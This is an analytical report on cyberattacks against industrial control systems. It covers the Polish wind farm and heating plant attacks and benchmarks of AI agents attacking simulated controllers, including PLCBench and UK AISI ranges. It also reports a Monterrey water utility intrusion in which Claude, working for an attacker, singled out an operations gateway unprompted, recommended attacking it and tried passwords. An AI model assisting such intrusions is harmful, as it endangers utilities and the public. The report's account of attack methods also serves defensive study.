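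The attackers came in through the firewalls, which also gave maintenance staff remote access and did not require multi-factor authentication. Firms in the industry often reuse the same accounts across sites, so CERT Polska thinks one stolen password may have opened several farms. The attackers reset every firewall at the end, which destroyed most of the evidence of when they arrived. The earliest trace dates from 8 December, when they changed settings on some local computers. On 25 December they searched the networks of all the farms that used one make of RTU.

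Most of the farms had Hitachi RTUs. The attackers replaced the firmware on these with a damaged copy, which made them restart endlessly. On RTUs of the other make, they deleted the files. They also gave the communication devices new passwords and unreachable addresses, erased some of the local computers, and in two cases disabled protective relays. At least part of the attack was automated, since the damage proceeded in order of network address. When the attack on one device failed, the devices after it in that part of the network were not damaged.

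These steps took product knowledge and a good guess about how installers work. Many devices still had their factory passwords, or a standard one from the installer. The damaged Hitachi software had a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared it beforehand. They did not need to know how many turbines a farm had or how its owner ran them, so each further farm took little extra work. But where a local computer had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived.

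The farms kept generating because the RTUs only passed on measurements and commands, like the satellite modems that Enercon's turbines lost in 2022. A closed breaker stays closed until something opens it. According to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*, most industrial devices carry on in their last known state when they lose communication. The distribution companies could no longer monitor the substations or switch anything in them remotely, so disconnecting a farm that day would have required someone to go there.

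The attackers nevertheless broke some of the equipment. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told SecurityWeek that engineers had found a way to repair the RTUs, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore on site. As with the converters in Ukraine in 2015, the attackers could break these devices without knowing anything about the flow of power.

### Whether thirty farms could have shaken the grid

CERT Polska says the attackers' access put generation at the farms at risk, but that even losing all 30 would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at the time. Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* reports that Dragos, however, thought a sudden loss of so much generation could disturb the frequency enough to cause failures elsewhere.

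The Polish assessment is more convincing for that day. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1,200 MW, roughly 5 per cent of Poland's total. The figure is second-hand, but it is well under half of the 3,000 MW loss for which the continental grid keeps fast reserves. Wind and solar farms also seldom all run at full output. Dragos itself expected any outages to be local. Its warning would be more convincing if attackers reached several times as many farms, which similar equipment might allow.

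### Nine months inside a heating plant

At the large combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and supplies the leftover heat to homes, investigators found traces of intruders from March 2025, nine months before the attack. Between March and July they took screenshots and looked through other machines' files, mostly on computers whose names marked them as part of the control system. They also copied the database of the network's accounts. Late in the year, intruders again collected passwords and information. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible both times, but the interest in control systems and the long pause after the first password theft suggest that they were.

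On 29 December the attackers used the network's own management tools to distribute a data-wiping program, which ESET named DynoWiper. It had started on more than 100 machines when the plant's security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it. A slightly changed version failed the same day. The attackers also tried to overwrite server disks directly and destroyed some data, but the heat supply was not interrupted.

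The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) quotes CERT Polska as saying that the attack did not achieve its "intended effect of disrupting heat supply to end users". CERT Polska's full report describes the aim as irreversibly destroying data. Both can be true if the attackers expected the plant to stop once its computers were wiped. It is unclear whether it would have stopped. A plant's controllers may keep it running without the office computers, and even without the operators' screens, but the staff may decide that running it without the screens is unsafe.

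At the large plant, the intruders' program attacked files, and ordinary security software stopped it. CERT Polska describes no attempt to change a controller there, so the attack's failure is poor evidence that the intruders had learned too little about boilers and turbines. Months of theft had given them passwords to reach almost any computer in the organisation, and they may also have learned a good deal about the control system without using it.

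CERT Polska regards the manufacturer as a target of opportunity with no link to the energy companies. Somebody had stolen its firewall settings and posted them on a criminal forum. The attackers had programmed the firewall to send them passwords every week, so they probably had access for some time before the attack. They used a different erasing program there, and CERT Polska suspects that a language model wrote its central part. The comments in the code made no sense, and a method apparently meant to save time was slower than overwriting each file. Nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that the attackers knew what the company made or how it made it.

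### The outage that staff blamed on a contractor

At about seven the same morning, a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's water stopped at a site that heats the homes of some 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the staff assumed one of them had made an error and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and decided to investigate. According to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026), its head, Marcin Dudek, said that what "first looked like human error" led to a three-month hunt. At Petro Rabigh, by contrast, the absence of scheduled work had helped expose the intruders.

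The attackers reached this plant from one of the wind farms. The distribution company used a private mobile network to communicate with small sites, and any device on it could contact any other. One device, a controller at the heating plant, still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control system. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the farm and the plant had no direct relationship apart from this network. The attackers may well have found the plant by searching the network rather than choosing it beforehand.

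The attackers started searching on 18 December and explored the plant's network until 25 December. The Record's count of 11 days of reconnaissance includes the days between the last recorded exploration and the attack. By 21 December, one of the attackers' scans began at the address of the control-room system, which CERT Polska takes as a sign that they had already identified the valuable targets. On 25 December they connected to three Siemens controllers.

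On 29 December the attackers were active in the plant from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. They opened the control-room system's web page, then connected to three different types of Siemens controller, returning to the page between connections. Plant staff told investigators that the attackers had stopped the controllers and locked them with a password. A program also disabled ten network devices in the same way as at the farms. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still connected. Staff reset the controllers and loaded saved copies of the programs, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs.

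Customers kept their heat and electricity, which CERT Polska credits to the operators' quick response. The saved programs mattered as much as the speed, because the same attack would have caused a longer outage at a plant whose engineers had no saved copies or only ones years out of date.

Stopping a controller requires knowledge of the product but not of the steam process. Finding the controllers that mattered took some site-specific knowledge, and the control-room page may have supplied part of it, much as the labelled screens did in Ukraine in 2015. The attackers failed to connect to one group of motor drives because they looked for the drives' settings pages in the wrong place, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. About a week of exploration was enough for them to interrupt the plant, though they still did not fully know its equipment.

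### What Dragos thought the attackers knew

Dragos, which helped one of the victims, published its analysis a few days before CERT Polska's first report. It argued that to take over the RTUs, the attackers needed to understand the devices' flaws and also have "knowledge of their specific implementation" (quoted by SecurityWeek). Dragos said the attackers' success at about 30 sites suggested that they had mapped common configurations and operating patterns.

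CERT Polska's findings support a narrower version of this. The common configurations included factory passwords and standard accounts, which an attacker can learn from manuals, an installer or one compromised site. The attackers also tried to log in to the smaller heating plant's firewall with a username associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable sites. They had evidently studied how such firms work, but the username failed at the heating plant.

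Knowledge of an installer's habits falls between product knowledge and site-specific knowledge. It applies to every site the company has set up, until the company changes its practice or a site's owner departs from it. An attacker who has it can disable communications at many farms without studying any of them individually.

The attackers would have needed more than their existing access to cause an outage at those farms. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* says that the access could enable operational effects if attackers "develop deeper knowledge of specific site configurations" or reach more sites at once. According to Zero Day, Dragos thought that each site required different manual actions to produce an effect, whereas CERT Polska found that the destruction was partly automatic. These findings are compatible because a damaged copy of the software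 disables an RTU wherever the same model is in use, while a command to open a breaker has to match how that particular substation was set up.

### The dispute over who did it

ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos tracks the group as Electrum, a name it does not treat as exactly equivalent to Sandworm. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in the intrusions overlapped with those of a different group. The Hacker News reports that analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between DynoWiper and Sandworm's older tools, but judged it too weak to show who wrote DynoWiper, and could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part in the attack.

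In July 2026 the British government and the EU's member states formally blamed Centre 16. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, refers to sabotage of heat and power plants, in the plural. CERT Polska's August report does not say who attacked the smaller plant, but a separate group is unlikely because the attack came through the farm. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, still listed both attributions at the end of July. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

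The public evidence favours the FSB, because CERT Polska's match between networks is more specific than the resemblance between programs. The governments may also have unpublished evidence. Who carried out the attack affects how to interpret the farms' survival. If it was Sandworm, inexperience would be a poor explanation for the failure to open breakers in Poland, because the group had opened them in three successful attacks in Ukraine. The FSB group had shown a strong interest in the energy sector, but CERT Polska knows of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to it.

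### A failed blackout or plain destruction

If the attackers wanted a blackout at the farms, they may not have known enough to cause one. Dragos thought the operation looked rushed and, according to SecurityWeek, that tailoring an attack to each site takes a great deal of time. The dates in the erasing programs are consistent with a rushed operation. One version dates from 26 December, three days before the attack, and the attackers seem to have built another on the afternoon of the attack, after the first had failed. Such dates are easy to forge, but these match the known events. In April 2022, Sandworm had written the details of eight Ukrainian substations into its malware before trying to open their breakers, and nobody has found anything similar in Poland.

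The attackers destroyed the RTUs without any sign of having sent a command first, which suggests that they were not trying to open breakers. An attacker who wants to disconnect a farm needs its RTU to work until the command has gone through. The 2015 attackers opened the breakers and disabled equipment to delay the recovery. The attackers in Poland also erased local computers that displayed the state of the substations and could have helped them learn the layout. Dragos cautions that the sites kept too few logs to rule out an attempt to open breakers.

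In January, CERT Polska called all the attacks it described purely destructive and compared them to arson. That description fits the farms and the erased files better than the smaller heating plant. Stopping a controller destroys nothing, and locking it with a password only makes sense if the aim is to prolong an interruption. The attackers also returned to the control-room page at the end, most likely to check the effect.

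Dragos's suggestion that the attackers were opportunistic explains most of the evidence. On this view, they did whatever harm they could with each device they reached. The devices at the farms mainly carried messages, so the farms lost communications. The controllers at the smaller heating plant ran a turbine, which stopped. The devices' functions would then explain the difference between losing control and losing power, and the attackers may never have tested whether they knew enough to black out a farm. Their success at the heating plant shows that they could interrupt an unfamiliar process after about a week, but it is little evidence of whether they could damage one.

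Some officials described the danger of a blackout as greater than this evidence supports. A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing one, and the British government said 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's figure of almost half a million refers to heating customers, and neither of its reports describes how erasing the large plant's computers would have cut off those customers' electricity.

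## AI agents tested on industrial controllers

The intruders who stopped a turbine at the Polish heating plant had explored its network for about a week beforehand. Several research groups have tested how much of that work an AI agent can do by itself. An agent in these tests is a language model that runs commands on a computer and uses the results to choose its next command.

*PLCBench*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and two partner universities, is the most useful of these tests for judging how much site knowledge matters. Most tests of AI hacking end once the agent has broken into a computer. In *PLCBench*, a run succeeded only if a process moved into a harmful condition and stayed there, and the researchers recorded how far each failed run got.

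### What the agents had to find out

The team used four commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each one ran its program as it would in a plant, but a computer simulated the plant, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The computer received the controller's commands for the valves, pumps or heaters, calculated how the process would respond, and sent back new sensor readings. The four simulated processes were a tank whose level has to stay within bounds, a heating process, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks.

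Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, the harmful condition to bring about, and a limited set of live readings. It also had programming tools and public software for common industrial protocols. The team did not tell the agents which protocol the controller used, where each variable was stored in its memory, what each variable meant, or what program it ran. The agents therefore had to work out the details of the control system, but they already knew what kind of plant it ran and what would count as harm.

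The five models were OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs (5 models × 4 controllers × 4 processes × 3 attempts). Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions. To succeed, the agent had to keep the process in the harmful condition for 30 consecutive seconds. Software that the agent could not access recorded the network traffic and the state of the process, and fixed rules, not the agent's own claim, determined whether it had succeeded.

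Before the runs, the team left each setup alone for an hour to check that it did not drift into the harmful condition. They also confirmed that the condition could be reached by running a script that contained the details they would withhold from the agents.

### Where the runs ended

| Furthest point the run reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Did not find the controller's protocol service | 49 |
| Found the service but got no valid reading | 49 |
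| Got a reading but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 |
| Changed a relevant variable but did not hold the harmful condition | 62 |
| Held the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents succeeded in 31.3 per cent of runs. They never obtained a valid reading in 98 runs, 96 of which involved the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. On the Beckhoff, they found the right service every time but got a reading in only 12 of 60 runs. On the Mitsubishi, they found the service in only 12 runs and got a reading in all 12. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got a reading from either controller.

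These early failures mostly reflect missing product knowledge. Someone who has learned to communicate with one controller model can do so at any plant that uses it. The team tested only one controller of each make, so they could not tell whether the protocol or some other feature caused the trouble. In 60 further runs, they replaced the hardware with software-simulated controllers that all used one widespread protocol. The agents changed a relevant variable in all 60 runs and succeeded in 30.

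Of the 142 runs in which an agent got a valid reading from a controller, 137 included a change to a variable that affected the process, and in the median case this happened by the eighteenth action. Agents matched signals to equipment this quickly because each simulated process had only a few sensors and devices, so they could try candidates one at a time and watch the readings. The same approach would take far longer in a refinery with thousands of variables.

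In the 62 runs that failed later, the agents could change the process but not control it. The controllers kept running their own programs, which counteracted the agents' changes. The four linked tanks were the hardest because the goal was to overfill one tank while keeping another within a narrow band, and water moving through the system affected both. The agents succeeded there in 11 of the 33 runs in which they had changed a relevant variable, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank.

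GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79 per cent), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19 per cent). GPT 5.5 was the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts for only 9 of the 16 combinations. Reliability matters because an intruder at a working plant may not get a second attempt.

### What better readings were worth

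The researchers repeated 90 of the runs on the two controllers that had caused little trouble, using all five models and every process except the single tank. The agents had originally seen only basic readings, but in the repeats they also saw intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loops, and short summaries of recent behaviour. They still could not see the protocol details, the controller's program, or the meaning of the variables in the controller's memory.

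With the basic readings, the agents changed a relevant variable in 86 of the 90 runs and held the harmful condition in 38 of those, or 44.2 per cent. With the detailed readings, they changed a relevant variable in 89 runs and succeeded in 57, or 64.0 per cent. Both percentages exclude the runs in which the agent never changed a relevant variable, so a better grasp of the protocol cannot explain the difference. In the runs that were counted, the agents still had to choose changes that would move the process to a certain state and keep it there, which depends on understanding how the process and its controls respond.

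If the level in a tank stops rising although the agent has set the inlet valve to open, the controller may have closed the valve again, or the outflow may have caught up with the inflow. An agent that sees only the level has to guess which happened, but it can tell if it also sees the state of the control loop. Operators and engineers often have such information on their screens, so an intruder who reaches the control room would probably have it too. The researchers recommend that owners avoid letting the same people see detailed readings and change the process.

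The experiment measured the value of knowing a plant's current state, but not the other parts of process knowledge, such as how the plant was built or what it can withstand. Some of the gain may have come from the summaries, which spared the agents from comparing readings over time. GPT 5.5 succeeded in at least 17 of its 18 runs with the basic readings, so nearly all the improvement must have come from the four weaker models. The basic readings were enough for GPT 5.5 to control processes this simple, and the test cannot show how much extra information it would need at a more complicated plant.

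Human attackers have also found it easier to send a command than to choose a damaging one. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) draws on the security firm Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. In one of them, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The article attributes the damage to knowledge of refrigeration, since sending a command to a controller has been easy for years. By contrast, in ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, the part that spreads on USB sticks was finished but the part meant to interfere with the water was not.

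### Testing the claim of "eroding friction"

The Zhejiang team concludes that complex protocols, undocumented variables and limited knowledge of the target can slow an agent down but will not stop it if it can work out the missing facts during the attack. They call these obstacles "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries". The results support this well for protocols and variables, because agents succeeded at least once with every combination and the best model got past both obstacles much more often than the others.

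The support is weaker for knowledge of the target, because the researchers gave the agents some of the most important parts of it. They had built the process themselves, so they could describe it accurately, and they also gave the agents a harmful condition to aim for. An intruder at an unfamiliar plant would first have to work out what the plant does and which of its many possible conditions would cause harm.

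Each simulated plant also had only one controller and a simplified model of the physics, without the undocumented repairs or errors in pipe drawings that inspectors found at Millstone. The researchers state that their conclusions apply only to these single-controller setups.

The harmful conditions began before the process reached the limits that triggered each controller's protective logic, so an agent could succeed by keeping the process in a harmful state without defeating the protection. There was no separate safety system, and the protective logic ran in the same controller that the agent could change. The researchers say owners should therefore not let safety functions depend on variables that an intruder can overwrite.

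Nobody monitored the process during the runs. Agents held the process in an abnormal state for five seconds in 115 runs, but in 40 of those they failed to hold the full harmful condition for 30 seconds. Staff at a real plant might have used that time to respond, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not test equipment damage, so the results do not show whether a real tank would burst after staying too full for 30 seconds. The simulated tank does not.

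After every run, the researchers restored the controller and the process to their starting state. The agents carried nothing over between runs, so the resets did not help them learn. But because of the resets, a failed attempt had no lasting consequences, unlike the failed attempts at Petro Rabigh. An agent that pushed a real process into its safety limits could cause a shutdown that ended its own attack, or break equipment that the attacker needed for the next step.

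Other features of the test made it harder for the agents than a real intrusion might be. They could not stop or reprogram the controllers, which is how the intruders interrupted the Polish heating plant. They had one hour, whereas real intruders have had weeks or months. They also had no project files, labelled operator screens or historian, any of which could have shown them what the variables meant. The researchers also counted refusals to take part as failures. The 31.3 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the same models could do at a working plant.

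### Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", an agent has to take over a corporate network in 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate range but not Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the model had got stuck on the basic IT part of Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, reported that a newer version of the same model had become the first to complete Cooling Tower,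 in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the three successes show that a model could complete the whole sequence without help.

AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access, and says the results do not show how models would do against defended systems. AISI also measured success differently from the Zhejiang test. *PLCBench* lists AISI's industrial scenario among tests that mainly measure whether the agent reaches a goal within the range, rather than whether it has a lasting effect on a running process. Cooling Tower is therefore evidence that an agent can get through a network to the industrial part, but weaker evidence of what it could do to a process once there.

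### Real equipment in a laboratory

In October 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reported on tests of AI models in a Virginia laboratory that imitates a factory. The laboratory has hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight objectives, and one model went from breaching the outer defences to acting in the control network in just over 16 minutes.

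The models found much of the site-specific information they needed inside the equipment. One discovered that the plant's supervisory software already had authorised connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study, describes how a model in the robot test read out the arm's protected zones and movement limits before moving it. A robotic arm is an easy case because its own computer stores the facts needed to control it, and the effect of a command is visible at once. A chemical process would be harder, because it may take an hour to respond and its limits may not be recorded anywhere on the network.

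The models also made mistakes and recovered from some of them. One changed the wrong version of an operators' screen and, when this had no effect, found the version in use and changed that. Some defences worked, at least for a while. A controller rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting on a motor prevented a model from starting it remotely.

The models had to wait for human approval before any action with a physical effect. InfoCom says they also needed approval before exploiting a weakness, and had received some general guidance along with the network boundaries. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models, and that no one has independently replicated the results. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it benefits if readers find the results alarming.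 The results are still useful evidence of speed, but completing eight out of eight objectives means little unless we know how hard they were.

Another laboratory test broke hardware by accident. In September 2026 the security firm Forescout reported that its researchers had used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one WAGO controller to work on another controller model. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the work destroyed a device and still needed a good deal of human guidance. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reports that significant obstacles remain before an AI model could do this without people. An attacker without a spare controller would have to experiment on the target's own equipment, where a similar mistake might destroy the controller needed for the attack.

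### When researchers supply the site's details

The security firm Frenos gave ten models what the Zhejiang team had withheld. It described an industrial target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal, then asked the models to plan an attack. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, along with thousands of smaller tests. The three best models succeeded in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that the other three leading commercial models scored between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent, and that the best of the four publicly downloadable models scored 36.2 per cent.

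These figures show that, when given the facts, the best models can plan well but many others cannot. The models only had to produce a plan, which the researchers judged in a simulation. Frenos said that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. It also said that the tests did not show that a model could find a target or carry out an attack by itself. A plan is also only as reliable as the information behind it, which may be out of date at a real plant.

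In an earlier exercise, the AI had even more help. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that the researchers wrote some of the tools in advance and chose the attacks to reproduce. The laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. That estimate applies to reproducing an attack that experts had already specified. An attacker who has to find a plant's weak points from inside its network has more to do.

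### Newer models

The Zhejiang team's best model was GPT 5.5, which OpenAI had released by May 2026. By December, OpenAI had newer models that were much better at working in unfamiliar networks. AISI tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated office network for a fictional research company. AISI had protected this network more heavily than its earlier ranges and had not planted a route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

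AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no staff were there to respond to alarms. A fault in the network also gave the models a better starting position than planned. The range had no industrial controllers, but the test is still relevant to attacks on them. Many intruders reach a plant through its office network, where the early Mythos Preview had got stuck in April. The models also had to make guesses about systems they had no description of, test those guesses, and repair their own tools. The agents faced similar work in the 98 *PLCBench* runs that ended without a reading.

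GPT 5.5 failed to change a relevant variable in eight of its 48 runs, and failed to hold the harmful condition in only two of the remaining 40. A newer model would probably fail less often at the first stage, although nobody has published such a result. A more capable agent might therefore succeed with almost every simulated process in the set, and researchers would then need harder ones to learn anything about the value of process knowledge. They could add several connected controllers, a separate safety system, operators who respond, and a plant that differs from its description.

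The most capable models are currently available only through their developers, who can monitor use and block some requests. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months.

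## AI in real intrusions: the Monterrey water utility and the Siemens warning

In January 2026, months before most of these laboratory tests, an intruder used commercial AI models inside the office network of the water and drainage company that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The break-in was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part that concerned the utility.

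Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. Investigators seldom have such direct evidence of AI use. In Poland, CERT Polska could only suspect that a language model had written part of one program. Dragos published its findings on 6 May, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

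The attacker mainly wanted data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records and compromised thousands of servers. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11 government organisations in addition to the utility.

### Inside the utility's network

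The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote grew to 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Another program, for controlling hijacked computers, went from a basic version to a reliable one in two days. Dragos estimates that the AI reduced days or weeks of development to hours.

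Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker did not ask Claude to look for control systems. Claude picked out a server running vNode, a commercial product that carries data between a control system and office computers. Staff can use its web page to monitor and control industrial equipment. Claude identified the server as a gateway to the utility's operations, rated it a valuable target because water supply is critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. According to Dragos, this all happened within hours of the attacker getting into the office network.

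Claude then found that the web page asked for a single password. It read the vendor's documentation, listed factory passwords and others based on what it knew about the victim, and tried them automatically in two rounds. None worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any controls or gained a view of the industrial network.

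The password was apparently neither the factory default nor easy to guess. That was enough to stop an attack that would probably have succeeded at Aliquippa in 2023 or at many of the Polish wind and solar farms.

### What the AI supplied

Dragos sums up the case: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." This is true of the knowledge needed to find the gateway. Claude could identify what kind of product vNode was, explain why it mattered to a water company, and find its documentation. A control engineer would have known most of this, but the attacker wasn't one and had shown no interest in the utility's controls.

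Claude's more important contribution was noticing, without being asked, that the vNode server mattered more than the others on the network, since an attacker could have learned what vNode does from a search engine. Dragos points out that far more intruders target office networks than control systems, so AI could lead many of them to equipment they would otherwise have overlooked. Dragos, an experienced firm, also estimates that a person would have needed considerably longer to map the network and rank its systems, but nobody ran the same intrusion without AI for comparison.

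All of this was product knowledge, and much of it came from public documents. The intrusion ended before the attacker needed to understand how Monterrey's pumps and drains behave. If a password had worked, the web page might have shown labelled readings and perhaps controls for some of the equipment. The attacker would still have had to find out which pumps supply or drain which districts, how much water the drains can hold when a pump stops, and how quickly staff can start one by hand. Some of this might have been on the web page, but some depends on the city's layout and the habits of the staff on shift.

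Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey intrusion supports his claim only for the steps up to the login page.

Dragos is more cautious, writing that "current AI models do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" and that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Dragos sells monitoring and protection for control systems, so it would gain more from alarm than from reassurance, which makes this judgment more believable. Its commercial interest gives more reason to question its advice that prevention alone will become less effective and that owners also need systems to detect intruders. The advice may well be right, but in Monterrey the preventive measure worked.

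The judgment about current models also dates from May 2026 and concerns an intrusion in January. GPT-4.1 was already an old model by then, and newer ones have since brought simulated processes into harmful conditions in laboratories. A more capable model might have found another way past the login page, but it would not have been better at guessing a strong password.

### The August warning

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned owners that attackers are targeting almost the whole range of Siemens S7 controllers, including safety controllers in one series. S7 controllers are used in plants of every kind. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use public scanning services to find poorly protected controllers that are exposed to the internet. They then use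 AI to write scripts from public information about the products. The scripts imitate ordinary monitoring software and can read or change a controller's memory, settings and program.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They give no timings and do not say how many sites the attackers reached or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The claim is credible because the scripts use an existing open-source library for communicating with Siemens controllers, and language models are good at combining published code for a new purpose.

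The agencies report no confirmed sabotage. They describe the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, and list stopped processes, accidents and broken equipment as possible consequences. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

The attackers also wrote to the memory of some controllers, which the agencies think may have been a test or preparation for a later attack. The agencies believe the attackers are reading from controllers to learn about the sites those controllers run. If so, AI-written scripts are already collecting site-specific knowledge. Copying a controller's memory is only a first step towards understanding a plant, since the copy may lack readable names. The advisory does not indicate how well the attackers understood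 what they copied.

The August advisory does not identify the attackers or link the AI-written scripts to any of the following incidents, though people could easily connect them. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) recounts an April warning from federal agencies that hackers linked to Iran were changing project files and operators' displays on Rockwell controllers. The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*, a Reuters report, mentions at least 30 incidents at water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. By autumn the FBI was investigating incidents in at least seven states, some of which had caused low water pressure or flooded facilities, according to HeadTopics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی*, a Persian news report.

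### Refrigerators in France

The most destructive attack on control systems disclosed between September and December 2026 was on supermarkets. On 11 and 12 October, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment, and food losses estimated at tens of millions of euros. On 2 November, a second wave hit shops in at least nine European countries and stores of blood products in France. France blamed a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and issued arrest warrants for three of its members. Iran denied the accusation.

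The attackers needed to know what the controllers do and that defrosting warms the equipment, but they probably needed to know very little about any individual shop. Many shops used similar controllers that were open to the internet, so the attackers could repeat one change hundreds of times. The damage was much worse than in the 2023 Unitronics attacks because the attackers in France changed a setting that controlled heat.

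Several findings suggest that AI might have helped. The American intelligence firm Recorded Future tracks a group that probably belongs to the same Iranian unit and overlaps with CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Unitronics attacks. It found software on the group's servers that gives access to several AI models through one interface, but it has not independently connected those servers with the French attacks. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli report from December, mentions possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, but says nobody has proved that Claude was used in an attack. In 2024, OpenAI had already banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who were using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment.

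Sabin (2026) reported the findings for Axios that month in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*. "Gearing up" fairly describes a group that has installed AI tools. The public evidence doesn't rule out that the group also used them in France, in which case the phrase would be too weak.

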